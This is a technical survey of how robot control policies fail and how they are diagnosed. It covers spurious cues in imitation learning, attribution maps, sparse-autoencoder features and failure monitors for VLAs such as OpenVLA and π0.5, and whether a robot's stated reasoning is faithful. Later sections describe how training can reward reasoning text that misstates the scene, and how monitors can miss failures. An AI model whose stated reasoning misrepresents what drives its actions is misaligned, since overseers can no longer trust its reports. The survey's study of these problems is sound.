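On MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trying out policies identified the true causes and came close to the performance of a policy trained without the misleading input, after tens of runs. It also improved results in all three games. Expert queries closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, but took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on the first task and tens of thousands on the second. In the games, expert queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

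The method depends on having separate variables. For the games, de Haan and colleagues trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. If one number combines information about the lamp and the pedestrian, no choice of $G$ can hide one and keep the other. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's variables, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

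Someone also has to run the candidate policies. In the example with three variables, half of them ignore pedestrians, so nobody should test them on a public road. A simulator would be safer, but its lamp and pedestrians would have to behave like real ones.

Later methods require less. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case in which a policy that sees recent history learns to repeat the previous action. Because the false cue is known in advance, the method can train on recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene only on each run's starting state, without expert queries or rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influenced the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

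### What an attribution map would show

An engineer with a finished policy might first try to find the false cue with an attribution map, which colours each part of an image according to its contribution to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the output $F$ would change if pixel $x_i$ changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline $\bar x$, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients on the way from one to the other:

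$$(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A toy policy brakes when $F=0.5\,p+4\,b$ exceeds 1, where $p$ is 1 if a pedestrian is in view, $b$ is 1 if the lamp is lit, and each is 0 otherwise. Both are 0 in the baseline.

| Situation | $F$ | Action | Gradient: pedestrian / lamp | Integrated gradients: pedestrian / lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, lamp off | 0.5 | Does not brake | 0.5 / 4 | 0.5 / 0 |
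| Pedestrian, lamp lit | 4.5 | Brakes | 0.5 / 4 | 0.5 / 4 |

In the dangerous situation, integrated gradients highlights only the pedestrian, so an engineer could conclude that the policy is using the right cue, even though it gives the pedestrian too little weight to brake. The gradient does highlight the lamp in this situation, and both methods highlight it once it is lit. But a map of the policy's inputs doesn't show what caused them, so the engineer still has to realise that braking turns the lamp on. Otherwise, the engineer might think it sensible for the policy to look at a brake lamp when braking.

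### Tests with planted false cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a false cue that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a cue to one class of images, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if none of the cues did so more than 10% of the time. They therefore knew what a correct explanation would highlight.

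For the tag, the researchers measured how closely maps from four attribution methods resembled an ideal map of the tag alone. On their similarity score, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. On tagged images, the faulty classifiers' maps scored from 0.47 to 0.88. The sound classifiers' maps scored almost as high, from 0.41 to 0.81, although these classifiers ignored the tag. A bright spot on the tag was therefore poor evidence that a classifier relied on it. For the blurred background, no attribution method was reliable even when the user knew what to look for.

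An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of such images do not reveal the fault. Their scores are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the maps of sound and faulty classifiers were only weakly similar (0.32 to 0.42), so the fault did affect the maps. But an engineer usually has no sound classifier for comparison, and an unusual map of an untagged X-ray doesn't point to a tag.

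They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The study covered SmoothGrad maps, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on an answer. The table gives median ratings.

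| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered their rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, so the explanations raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the classifier. TCAV also tests only the concepts that someone thinks to test.

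*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations of this kind may reveal unknown false cues. Both works study classifiers rather than robots, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiment with π0.5 at least shows that a robot policy's attention can be similarly misleading, since it followed the moved object while the arm mostly went to the old place.

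Engineers who suspect the lamp can test it more directly by switching it on while the road is empty and seeing whether the car brakes. If they suspect nothing in particular, they can cover one part of the image at a time and record which changes alter the car's action, although this would miss a cue such as blur that is spread over the whole background.

### Checking a learned reward feature by feature

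Explanations have done better when they consist of a few named features. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents REVEALE, a method for checking a reward function that a computer has inferred from ranked examples of behaviour. The function scores each state, and a planner looks for actions that lead to a high total score.

Several reward functions can fit the same examples. Suppose the recorded driver always stops for people walking dogs, and no example contains a dog alone. The computer may have inferred that the car should stop for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including leaves. REVEALE checks this as follows:

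1. A tester picks a state from the examples, such as a person crossing with two dogs.
2. The computer reports the reward for that state and how much each feature contributed.
3. If the tester rejects this explanation, perhaps because "dog" has almost no weight, the computer offers the explanation for another reward function that fits the examples. The tester chooses the better of the two.
4. The computer updates the reward function to agree with the tester's choices, and the check starts again.

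The tester can thus find an error about dogs on their own without an example of one. For a linear reward $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$, the gradient is the list of weights $w$. A tester who could write down the correct explanation would therefore specify the whole reward function. Choosing between two explanations provides less information. Under idealised assumptions, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices eliminate about 99% of them.

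Mahmud and colleagues tried this in five simulated domains. Existing methods stopped improving after 128 ranked examples for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because further examples did not contain the missing situations. REVEALE predicted the correct ranking of behaviour in new environments most accurately in four of the five domains when it was given choices between gradient explanations. It also learned to avoid water and lava, which the existing methods failed to do, but it still ran into a hazard about 11% of the time in the dog task.

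The type of explanation made a big difference. The saliency maps show only the size of each gradient, not its sign, so they can show that dogs matter but not whether the car should stop for them or seek them out. In the dog task, the average penalty with saliency maps was 15.6, compared with 4.2 for the existing method without explanations and 2.0 for the best possible behaviour.

These results show what accurate feedback can achieve, but not how well people would provide it, because Mahmud and colleagues describe no human participants and assume that all feedback is correct. The features also had names such as "dog" and "lava" from the start. If the braking policy came with a list in which "brake lamp" had a weight of 4 and "pedestrian" 0.5, most drivers would spot the mistake. A camera image has no such list, although researchers try to extract one from a network's internal values with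 tools such as sparse autoencoders.

### Explaining a failure to the person nearby

A person standing next to a stopped robot usually has a simpler question, which is how to get it going again. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied this with a simulated robot that carries items such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot follows a fixed plan (detect the item, grasp it, lift it and so on), and the researchers made it fail for six known reasons. They compared four kinds of explanation with none at all:

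| Content of the explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the item |
| Failed action and reason | It could not find the item because something hides it |
| Failed action and last completed action | It scanned the table but could not find the item |
| All of these | It scanned the table but could not find the item because something hides it |

They recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes even without explanations, assuming these people were not novices. The remaining 70 first judged six failures without help, then twelve more with the type of explanation assigned to them, naming the cause and a solution each time.

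People were better at identifying the cause of a fault when the explanation included the reason than when it left the reason out or when they got no explanation. Compared with no explanation, including the reason also helped them choose a solution, and mentioning the last completed action helped with both tasks. The full explanation worked best overall and was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people cannot see.

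Das and colleagues then trained a network to write the full version from the robot's state. Across ten training runs, it gave the right explanation about 82% of the time in an office it had not seen in training. In a second study, with 41 participants, explanations from the best of these networks clearly helped people identify causes, but the gain in choosing solutions was not quite statistically significant ($p=0.06$). Das and colleagues consider the network's explanations as effective as handwritten ones because they found no significant difference between the two. But with only 12 to 15 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

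The network needs training examples labelled with the correct cause. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, avoid this need by recording only whether each attempt succeeded. They simulated 20,000 attempts at a cube-stacking task with random positions, drop heights and colours, and learned which variables affect success. After a failure, a search changes these variables step by step until it finds the nearest combination that should succeed. The explanation is the difference between that combination and the failed one, for example that the robot released the cube too high and too far to the right. As in the brake-lamp case, choosing values at random matters because it keeps an irrelevant variable from varying with the true cause. The learned model was about 70% accurate on real robots, and its explanations can include only variables that its designers chose.

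Newer systems such as REFLECT and AHA use a separate model to describe what went wrong, and this model may also propose a correction. Wan and colleagues list AHA among the trained models that judge whether a policy has failed. A separate model can help even when nobody can read the policy, but it describes the run without access to the policy's internal workings. It could correctly report that the car with the false cue did not brake for a pedestrian, but it would give the same report if a dirty camera had caused the failure.

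### Getting the robot going and removing the cause

An explanation can be accurate and useful in the moment without containing what an engineer needs to prevent the next failure.

| Failure | What gets the robot through this run | What would remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The milk is out of reach | Somebody moves it closer | The robot stops nearer the table |
| The cube lands too far to the right | Somebody restacks it | Engineers find out why the gripper was off target |
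| The car does not brake for a pedestrian | A safety driver brakes | The policy learns to brake without using the lamp |

Das and colleagues measured whether people could choose an action of the kind in the middle column. Being able to do so helps in a kitchen or a warehouse, but the robot may stop for the same reason the next day. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's explanation also gives the size and direction of the error, but engineers still can't tell from it whether a sensor or a motor was the cause.

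Knowing about the lamp is not enough to fix the car's policy either. If engineers cover the dashboard without retraining the toy policy, it never brakes, because a pedestrian alone raises $F$ to only 0.5. They have to retrain it with the dashboard covered, which also hides the speedometer. If the new policy sees several images in a row, it may learn to keep braking because the images show that the car is already slowing down, which is the copycat problem again.

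Corrections from a safety driver could end the policy's reliance on the false cue even if nobody identified it. Whenever the driver brakes for a pedestrian while the lamp is off, the recording contradicts the lamp rule. DAgger eventually succeeded this way on MountainCar and Hopper, but on Hopper it needed tens of thousands of answers from the expert. Engineers who know the cue can collect examples that contradict it from the start.

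Whichever correction they choose, they need to test it by letting the car approach dummy pedestrians with the lamp off and counting how often it brakes.

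## Reading a robot policy's internal features to diagnose failure

To find errors such as the braking policy's reliance on the lamp, researchers can try to extract readable features from the numbers a network computes to produce an action. Ahmed and colleagues do this with MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), which names features inside a VLA, monitors them while the robot runs, raises an alarm when they depart from their usual pattern, and describes what went wrong.

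In one task, an arm has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. If the gripper closes short of the bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too early. An engineer might need different training data to correct each error.

### Splitting an activation into features

At every step, each layer of the network produces a vector, called an activation, for each token of the image, the instruction and the next action. In OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Almost none of them are zero, and none has a meaning a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more quantities than a vector has coordinates and spreads each quantity over many coordinates.

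A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $u_i$ chosen from a large dictionary:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is $f_i(x)$ multiplied by a fixed scale, and it measures how strongly feature $i$ is on. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

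$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i(x).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$, and $x=(2,2)$. The autoencoder could combine the first two directions with a coefficient of 2 each, for a penalty of $4\lambda$, or use only the diagonal one with a coefficient of 2.83, for a penalty of $2.83\lambda$. Both reconstruct $x$, so training favours the diagonal feature, which has the lower penalty. If the network often produces vectors along that diagonal, the feature may correspond to something meaningful.

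For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on recorded runs, without labels describing what happened in them. Only about 50 features are active for any one vector.

### Choosing and testing a name

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. MIND instead starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the action that the policy is about to output, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each is true. For feature $i$ and concept $c$,

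$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{frames where } i \text{ fires and } c \text{ is true}}{\text{frames where } i \text{ fires}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{frames where } i \text{ fires and } c \text{ is true}}{\text{frames where } c \text{ is true}}.$$

If a feature fires on 100 frames, the gripper is about to close on 95 of them, and it is about to close on 400 frames in all, precision is 95% and recall is 24%. The naming procedure goes like this:

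1. Compare the feature with every concept at four firing levels, from any activation above zero to 30% of the feature's maximum.
2. Keep the combinations with at least 90% precision, 5% recall and 50 firings.
3. Choose the one with the highest recall.
4. Test the name on held-out episodes without changing it. It has to meet the same limits, with firings in at least five episodes and no more than half of them from any one.

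The names for OpenVLA's features came from nine tasks with twelve starting states each. In each dictionary, between 28 and 59 features had names that still held at eight new starting states, and some also held on a tenth task. The same procedure found no valid names for the network's raw coordinates, its neurons or random directions, or in an untrained copy of the network. This is good evidence that the names are not just interpretations fitted to a few striking images.

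The advantage is smaller for networks with a separate action expert, a module that produces the movements. In simulation, MIND named 42 to 53 concepts per task in π0.5, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates. In LingBot-VLA, it named 37 to 39 on a pot-lifting task, compared with 29 for raw coordinates.

### Holding a feature on while the robot runs

A feature that fires whenever the arm is about to move up could be a by-product that the policy never uses. To test for this, Ahmed and colleagues clamped single features at 1.5 times their highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. They then counted the steps in which the action went in the direction the feature was named for. The table shows four of the 14 tests.

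| Clamped feature | No clamp | Clamped | Other features clamped instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forwards or back (+x), Spatial tasks | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Move up, Object tasks | 14% | 100% | 13% |
| Move down, Object tasks | 35% | 54% | 20% |
| Turn, Goal tasks | 14% | 92% | 14% |

For 12 of the 14 movements, the clamp raised the share from at most 25% to at least 92%. In the straight-line tests among these 12, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from where it would have been without the clamp after 20 steps. These features therefore influence OpenVLA's actions. But all 14 tests covered arm movements, so they don't show that the "gripper closing next" feature controls the gripper.

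On π0.5, the clamp had the opposite effect. Holding the "+x" feature on reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still right, because directions fitted with the correct labels point the wrong way too. That seems fair, since the feature does predict the movement. But an engineer who turned it up to push the arm towards +x would push it the other way. The team has not yet tried clamping on a physical robot.

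### The gripper that closes too early

Ahmed and colleagues explain the diagnosis with an invented set of six features, at a moment when the arm is still descending towards the bowl:

| Feature | Activation |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

MIND reports an early decision to close the gripper instead of a misjudged bowl position, because "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off. If the policy had misjudged the bowl's position, "gripper near the bowl" should be on even though the gripper is still too far away.

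The reasoning depends on what it means for a feature to be off, and the naming rule tests this only weakly. Suppose the gripper is near the bowl in half of 1,000 frames, and the feature has a precision of 95% and a recall of 30%. It fires on about 158 frames, 150 of them correctly. In the other 842 frames, the gripper is near the bowl 350 times, or 42% of the time. Seeing that the feature is off therefore lowers the probability that the gripper is near the bowl only from 50% to 42%. It would be stronger evidence if several features with the same name were off, or if one stayed off for a long time, but the rule allows a recall as low as 5%.

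A real OpenVLA failure looked similar, though less clear. The alarm came 32 steps after the run had gone wrong. The command to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had come on. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are on in every ordinary frame but were off here. An engineer can tell from this that something was unusual, but not what it was.

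### Raising the alarm

For each named feature, MIND records whether it is on, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it switched. Its basic monitor combines these numbers $z_j$ into a score, with weights $w_j$ learned from successful and failed runs. It raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a weighted sum, its distance from the average successful score $\bar s$ splits exactly into contributions:

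$$s-\bar s=\sum_j w_j\,(z_j-\bar z_j)$$

Adding up the terms for each concept shows which concepts caused the alarm. A language model then turns the record into a short note and may mention only concepts on the list.

The table compares this monitor with one that uses the full activations, which have no names. AUROC is the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm.

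| Policy and tasks | AUROC: named / full | False alarms: named / full |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3% / 2% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 / 0.91 | 5% / 7% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 / 0.92 | 5% / 7% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 / 0.60 | 4% / 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 / 0.63 | 2% / 3% |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.991 / 0.988 | 3% / 6% |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 / 0.74 | 13% / 13% |
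| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0% / 13% |

The named features detect failures about as well as the full activations, so using readable inputs loses little accuracy. In simulation with π0.5, they caught 99% of failures instead of 95%, and typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the run went wrong instead of 25. The false-alarm rate roughly halved, but with only 88 successful runs, that means about three false alarms instead of five. The LingBot-VLA scores are low partly because the monitors received only the first few frames of each run.

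Detection also trades off against explanation. The exact split works only for a weighted sum, but the π0.5 simulation result comes from a monitor based on decision trees. A combination of three monitors also did better than the weighted sum in the table, reaching 0.93 on OpenVLA's Object tasks and 0.97 on its Goal tasks.

On the real robot, the confidence intervals for both monitors in the table include chance performance. Other variants did better: the best one for the pot and lid caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, with one false alarm in eight successful runs. The best one for the cups caught 8 of 14 failures, also with one false alarm. Ahmed and colleagues had defined these variants before fitting them, but picking the best of several on so few runs probably makes it look better than it is. They attribute the weak results to short recordings,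 because the operator stopped failing runs about two seconds after they went wrong.

### An alarm without a reason

*SAFE* (2025) takes a simpler approach. Its detector feeds the activations from a VLA's last layer into a network of one or two layers, which outputs a single failure score. Training it only requires people to label each run as a success or a failure. The idea came from a plot of π0-FAST's activations, in which failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

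Across four simulated set-ups, the better of two versions of SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks not seen in training, compared with 0.74 for the best rival method. The detector adds less than a millisecond of computation per step. These scores aren't comparable with MIND's because the tests used different tasks and runs, and Ahmed and colleagues did not run SAFE as a baseline.

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs. With an error rate of 10%, at most 10% of new successful runs should trigger an alarm, provided they are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold. This guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. Exchangeability is also doubtful for a new task, although the detector may still work well there.

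If the robot only has to stop and call a person, SAFE's score may be enough, without a list of concepts. An engineer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know more, but MIND's notes are often wrong about the type of failure. They were right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple rule applied to the same record was right for 16. On the real robot, the notes were right for 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could score. For the cups, they were right for 4 of 10 failures, but they labeled at most two of the eight successful runs as normal.

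Ahmed and colleagues attribute these errors to missing concepts for the relevant phases of the task. They also report that between 85% and 89% of the language model's answers about OpenVLA runs agreed with the feature record. The notes are therefore fairly faithful to the record, but the record can omit the cause of the failure.

### General features or memorised episodes?

A feature is useful for diagnosis only if it means the same thing in new situations. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that the large majority of features in the VLAs they examined were memorised, meaning tied to particular training demonstrations. They labelled some features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest from statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature fires. A feature that comes on briefly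 at each grasp, across many tasks, is general. One that stays on through most of two nearly identical demonstrations is memorised. (*Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since reused four of these statistics to compare VLAs with policies that also predict future images.)

The general features could still steer the robot across tasks and scenes. Swann and colleagues also observed that fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger and more varied datasets led to more general features. This suggests that memorisation results partly from how engineers train the policy, so they may be able to reduce it.

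According to Ahmed and colleagues, the earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most a tenth of features as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. They argue that this result depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder, which mixes information about the bowl, the instruction and the coming action. MIND processes each token separately and finds many features whose names still fit on new episodes.

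In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide independent evidence that averaging can destroy information. They replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the policy continue. The policy succeeded in 81% of runs when the autoencoder handled each token separately, but in only 3% when it averaged the tokens. However, another policy, SmolVLA, did about equally well with both methods, and a third, X-VLA, did better with averaging.

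But the two sides are partly counting different things. At most 59 of the 16,384 features in an OpenVLA dictionary (under 0.4%) kept the names MIND gave them. Some unnamed features may also be general, since MIND can only use names on its list. Still, MIND has shown that some useful features are general, but not that most features are. Its π0.5 test in simulation also used new layouts of familiar tasks, so a feature tied to one task could have passed.

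Grant and colleagues also tested what a policy's activations represent as a whole. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the policy was running in a different scene with a different instruction. The arm's movements matched the recorded task 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, with the object moved 10 to 15 centimetres, the hand went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there.

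They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to absolute positions, which would explain why VLAs fail when objects move. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which are so close to the output that inserting old activations there is almost like replaying old movements. Without the insertion, the same policy went to the moved object. But they rightly point out that an object and its usual location tend to occur together in training data, so a feature called "near the bowl" may really mean "near the usual place of the bowl". Ahmed and colleagues reduced this risk for π0.5 in simulation by moving objects up to 13 centimetres.

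Even a complete set of names would describe only what the autoencoder captures. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced OpenVLA's activations in one layer at a time with reconstructions that accounted for at least 91% of the variance. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to between 0% and 35%, depending on the layer, while π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of runs. The small part of the activations that an autoencoder misses can therefore matter a lot to OpenVLA's behaviour. MIND only reads the activations, so it doesn't change the policy's behaviour in this way, but its OpenVLA dictionary for the Spatial tasks leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

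### Steering as a correction

If engineers can find a feature that makes the arm move slowly, they could turn it up instead of retraining the robot. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this with single neurons rather than a sparse autoencoder. Parts of each layer add up fixed vectors $w_i$, each multiplied by a neuron's activation $f_i(x)$:

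$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Each $w_i$ makes certain words in the network's vocabulary more likely. Häon and colleagues selected neurons whose top words included "slow", for example, and set their activations to a constant at every step. Raising a neuron's activation from 0.5 to 10 shifts the layer's output by $9.5\,w_i$. The weights stay the same, so engineers can switch the correction off at any time.

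In simulation with OpenVLA, steering with the "fast" neurons moved the arm 28% further on average than steering with the "slow" ones. On a real arm with π0-FAST, steering towards "low" produced the lowest paths, and steering towards "slow" produced the smallest movements. Steering towards "high" and "fast" made little difference, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast. Adding these words to the instruction had less effect than steering.

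In the speed test on the real arm, Häon and colleagues computed the steered actions but executed only the unsteered ones. The camera therefore never showed the consequences of moving slowly, so the test didn't measure steered behaviour in a closed loop. They also don't report how often the robot completed its task while steered. A slower arm may spill less, or it may get stuck, and they acknowledge that their groups of neurons can fail to separate "slow and careful" from "slow and stuck".

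Other experiments suggest that side effects can be severe. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped a π0.5 feature that did push the arm towards +x, the arm moved that way at every step and task success fell from 100% to zero. The clamp was strong, and they used it to test causation, not to improve the robot's performance. Grant and colleagues found that in most layers of π0.5's action expert, removing a feature at least halved task success in 40% or more of the combinations of feature and task they tested. Yet across all the networks, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of combinations of concept and task, probably because several features represented the same concept. Switching off one feature may therefore change nothing or stop the robot from working.

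In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues study gentler control with linear methods. Swann and colleagues describe that approach as making minimal changes while the robot runs in a closed loop.

MIND includes no recovery method. For the early-closing error, an engineer might try a rule that keeps the gripper open until "gripper near the bowl" activates. With a recall of 30%, that feature would be off in 70% of the frames in which closing is right, so the rule could also block good grasps. The engineer would have to test the rule on successful runs as well as failed ones.

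### Failures outside the recordings

Suppose an arm fails in 10% of its test runs, and engineers examine 20 of these failures and correctly diagnose them all as early closing. At 95% confidence, other causes could still account for up to 14% of failures, because $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. Even if a correction eliminated early closing, up to 1.4% of runs under the same conditions could still fail.

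The remaining rate could also be higher, because an early failure hides later ones. An arm that fails to grasp the bowl cannot drop it beside the plate. Once engineers correct the grasp, the arm attempts the placing step more often, and errors in that step become visible.

The 20 correct diagnoses do not set an upper limit on the failure rate in other conditions. They describe only runs that failed, and setting a limit requires knowing how many runs took place in those conditions and how many failed. If the owner replaces the bowl with a glass one, the arm could fail every time and all 20 diagnoses would still be correct.

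MIND may not recognise such failures either, since it learned its alarm from recorded failures. In the cup task, the best monitor caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, which ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. If a wet bowl slips out of the gripper and the list has no concept for slipping, the note might correctly report that "bowl lifted" never came on, but the engineer would still have to find out that the bowl was wet.

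## Robots that state their reasons before acting

Some VLAs write a readable account themselves, so nobody has to extract one from their activations. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that writes a short text about the scene and its next step before each set of ten robot-arm actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) records what this policy wrote for the instruction "turn on the stove". The policy wrote where the stove and its knob were, then that the arm was close to them, and finally that the next step was to turn the knob.

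When a robot states its reasons before acting, roboticists call it embodied chain-of-thought, after the intermediate steps that language models write before an answer. They hope people can read the robot's plan and correct it before anything goes wrong. A 2024 experiment cited by Trinh and colleagues provides some evidence for this. When researchers used human feedback to rewrite a policy's text, its success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. But Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, still consider the best form of such reasoning underexplored.

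### How DeepThinkVLA produces text and actions

DeepThinkVLA has 2.9 billion parameters and repeats this cycle:

1. The network receives the camera images and the instruction.
2. It writes the text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it.
3. It computes the next ten actions together in a single pass. Each action consists of seven numbers for movement, rotation and the gripper. All 70 numbers can draw on the images, the instruction and the finished text.
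4. The arm carries out the ten actions, and the network starts again with new images and a new text.

Yin and colleagues write this as

$$P(A,R\mid V,L)=P(A\mid V,L,R)\,P(R\mid V,L),$$

where $V$ stands for the images, $L$ for the instruction, $R$ for the reasoning text and $A$ for the actions. The equation is a basic rule of probability, so it also holds for a policy that ignores its own text. For such a policy, $P(A\mid V,L,R)$ simply equals $P(A\mid V,L)$. The text comes before the action, but the network still has the images and the instruction and can choose a movement from those alone.

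Training doesn't rule this out. The network first learns by imitation, but the people who demonstrated the LIBERO tasks didn't record their reasons. Yin and colleagues therefore had a large vision-language model write texts for the moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model write the rest, for 273,465 images in total. These texts are the models' guesses after the fact. The network then learns to reproduce the text and the action. If "the plate is on the left" always accompanies an image with the plate on the left, the network can predict "move left" equally well from either, and nothing in the training data makes it use the text rather than the image.

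Reinforcement learning follows. The reward depends on whether the task succeeded, plus a small amount for correct formatting, and nothing depends on what the text says about the scene. The method compares a group of runs and gives every token in run $i$ the same credit:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for the run. Suppose six of eight runs succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every token gets a credit of +0.58 if its run succeeded and −1.73 if it failed. If the robot wrote that it was holding the bowl when its gripper was empty, but recovered and finished the task, training encourages the false statement as much as the movements that corrected the mistake.

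### Running the policy without its text

Yin and colleagues tested what the text contributes on LIBERO:

| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning, trained and run with text | 97.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, trained and run without text | 93.8% |
| Trained with text, run with text | 96.8% |
| Trained with text, text removed at run time | 96.5% |
| Trained with text, random text at run time | 85.1% |

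The scores in the last three rows match those of the policy before reinforcement learning. Removing that policy's text lowered success by only 0.3 percentage points, well within chance for about 2,000 runs, even though computing actions took eight times as long with the text as without it. So the text seems to help mainly during training. Perhaps learning to describe objects improves the network's internal representation of them, which it can then use to choose actions without writing anything. But the policy doesn't ignore the text completely, since random text reduced success.

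The best evidence that the text affects actions comes from a simulated test with changed joint limits. Before reinforcement learning, the change reduced DeepThinkVLA's success by 32.0 points and that of a VLA that writes no text by 31.6. After reinforcement learning, the drop was 24.4 points with the text and 27.7 without it. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the text relevant to the action. That is plausible, but the difference is only 3.3 points, and removing the whole text can't show whether the policy was using its meaning. They also tested the policy on a real robot, but only after imitation training, and it succeeded in 45% of 60 runs.

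### Correct, faithful and actionable

A robot's stated reasoning is correct if its claims about the scene are true and the step it proposes is appropriate. It is faithful if it describes the process that produced the action. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, call reasoning actionable if correcting it changes the behaviour as intended. They use "correctability" to mean whether errors in the text can be detected and fixed while the policy is writing it.

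A text can have one of these properties without the others, as these examples with the bowl and the plate show:

| What happens | Correct | Faithful | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text places the plate on the left, where it is. The arm goes left because the plate was there in every demonstration. | Yes | No | No |
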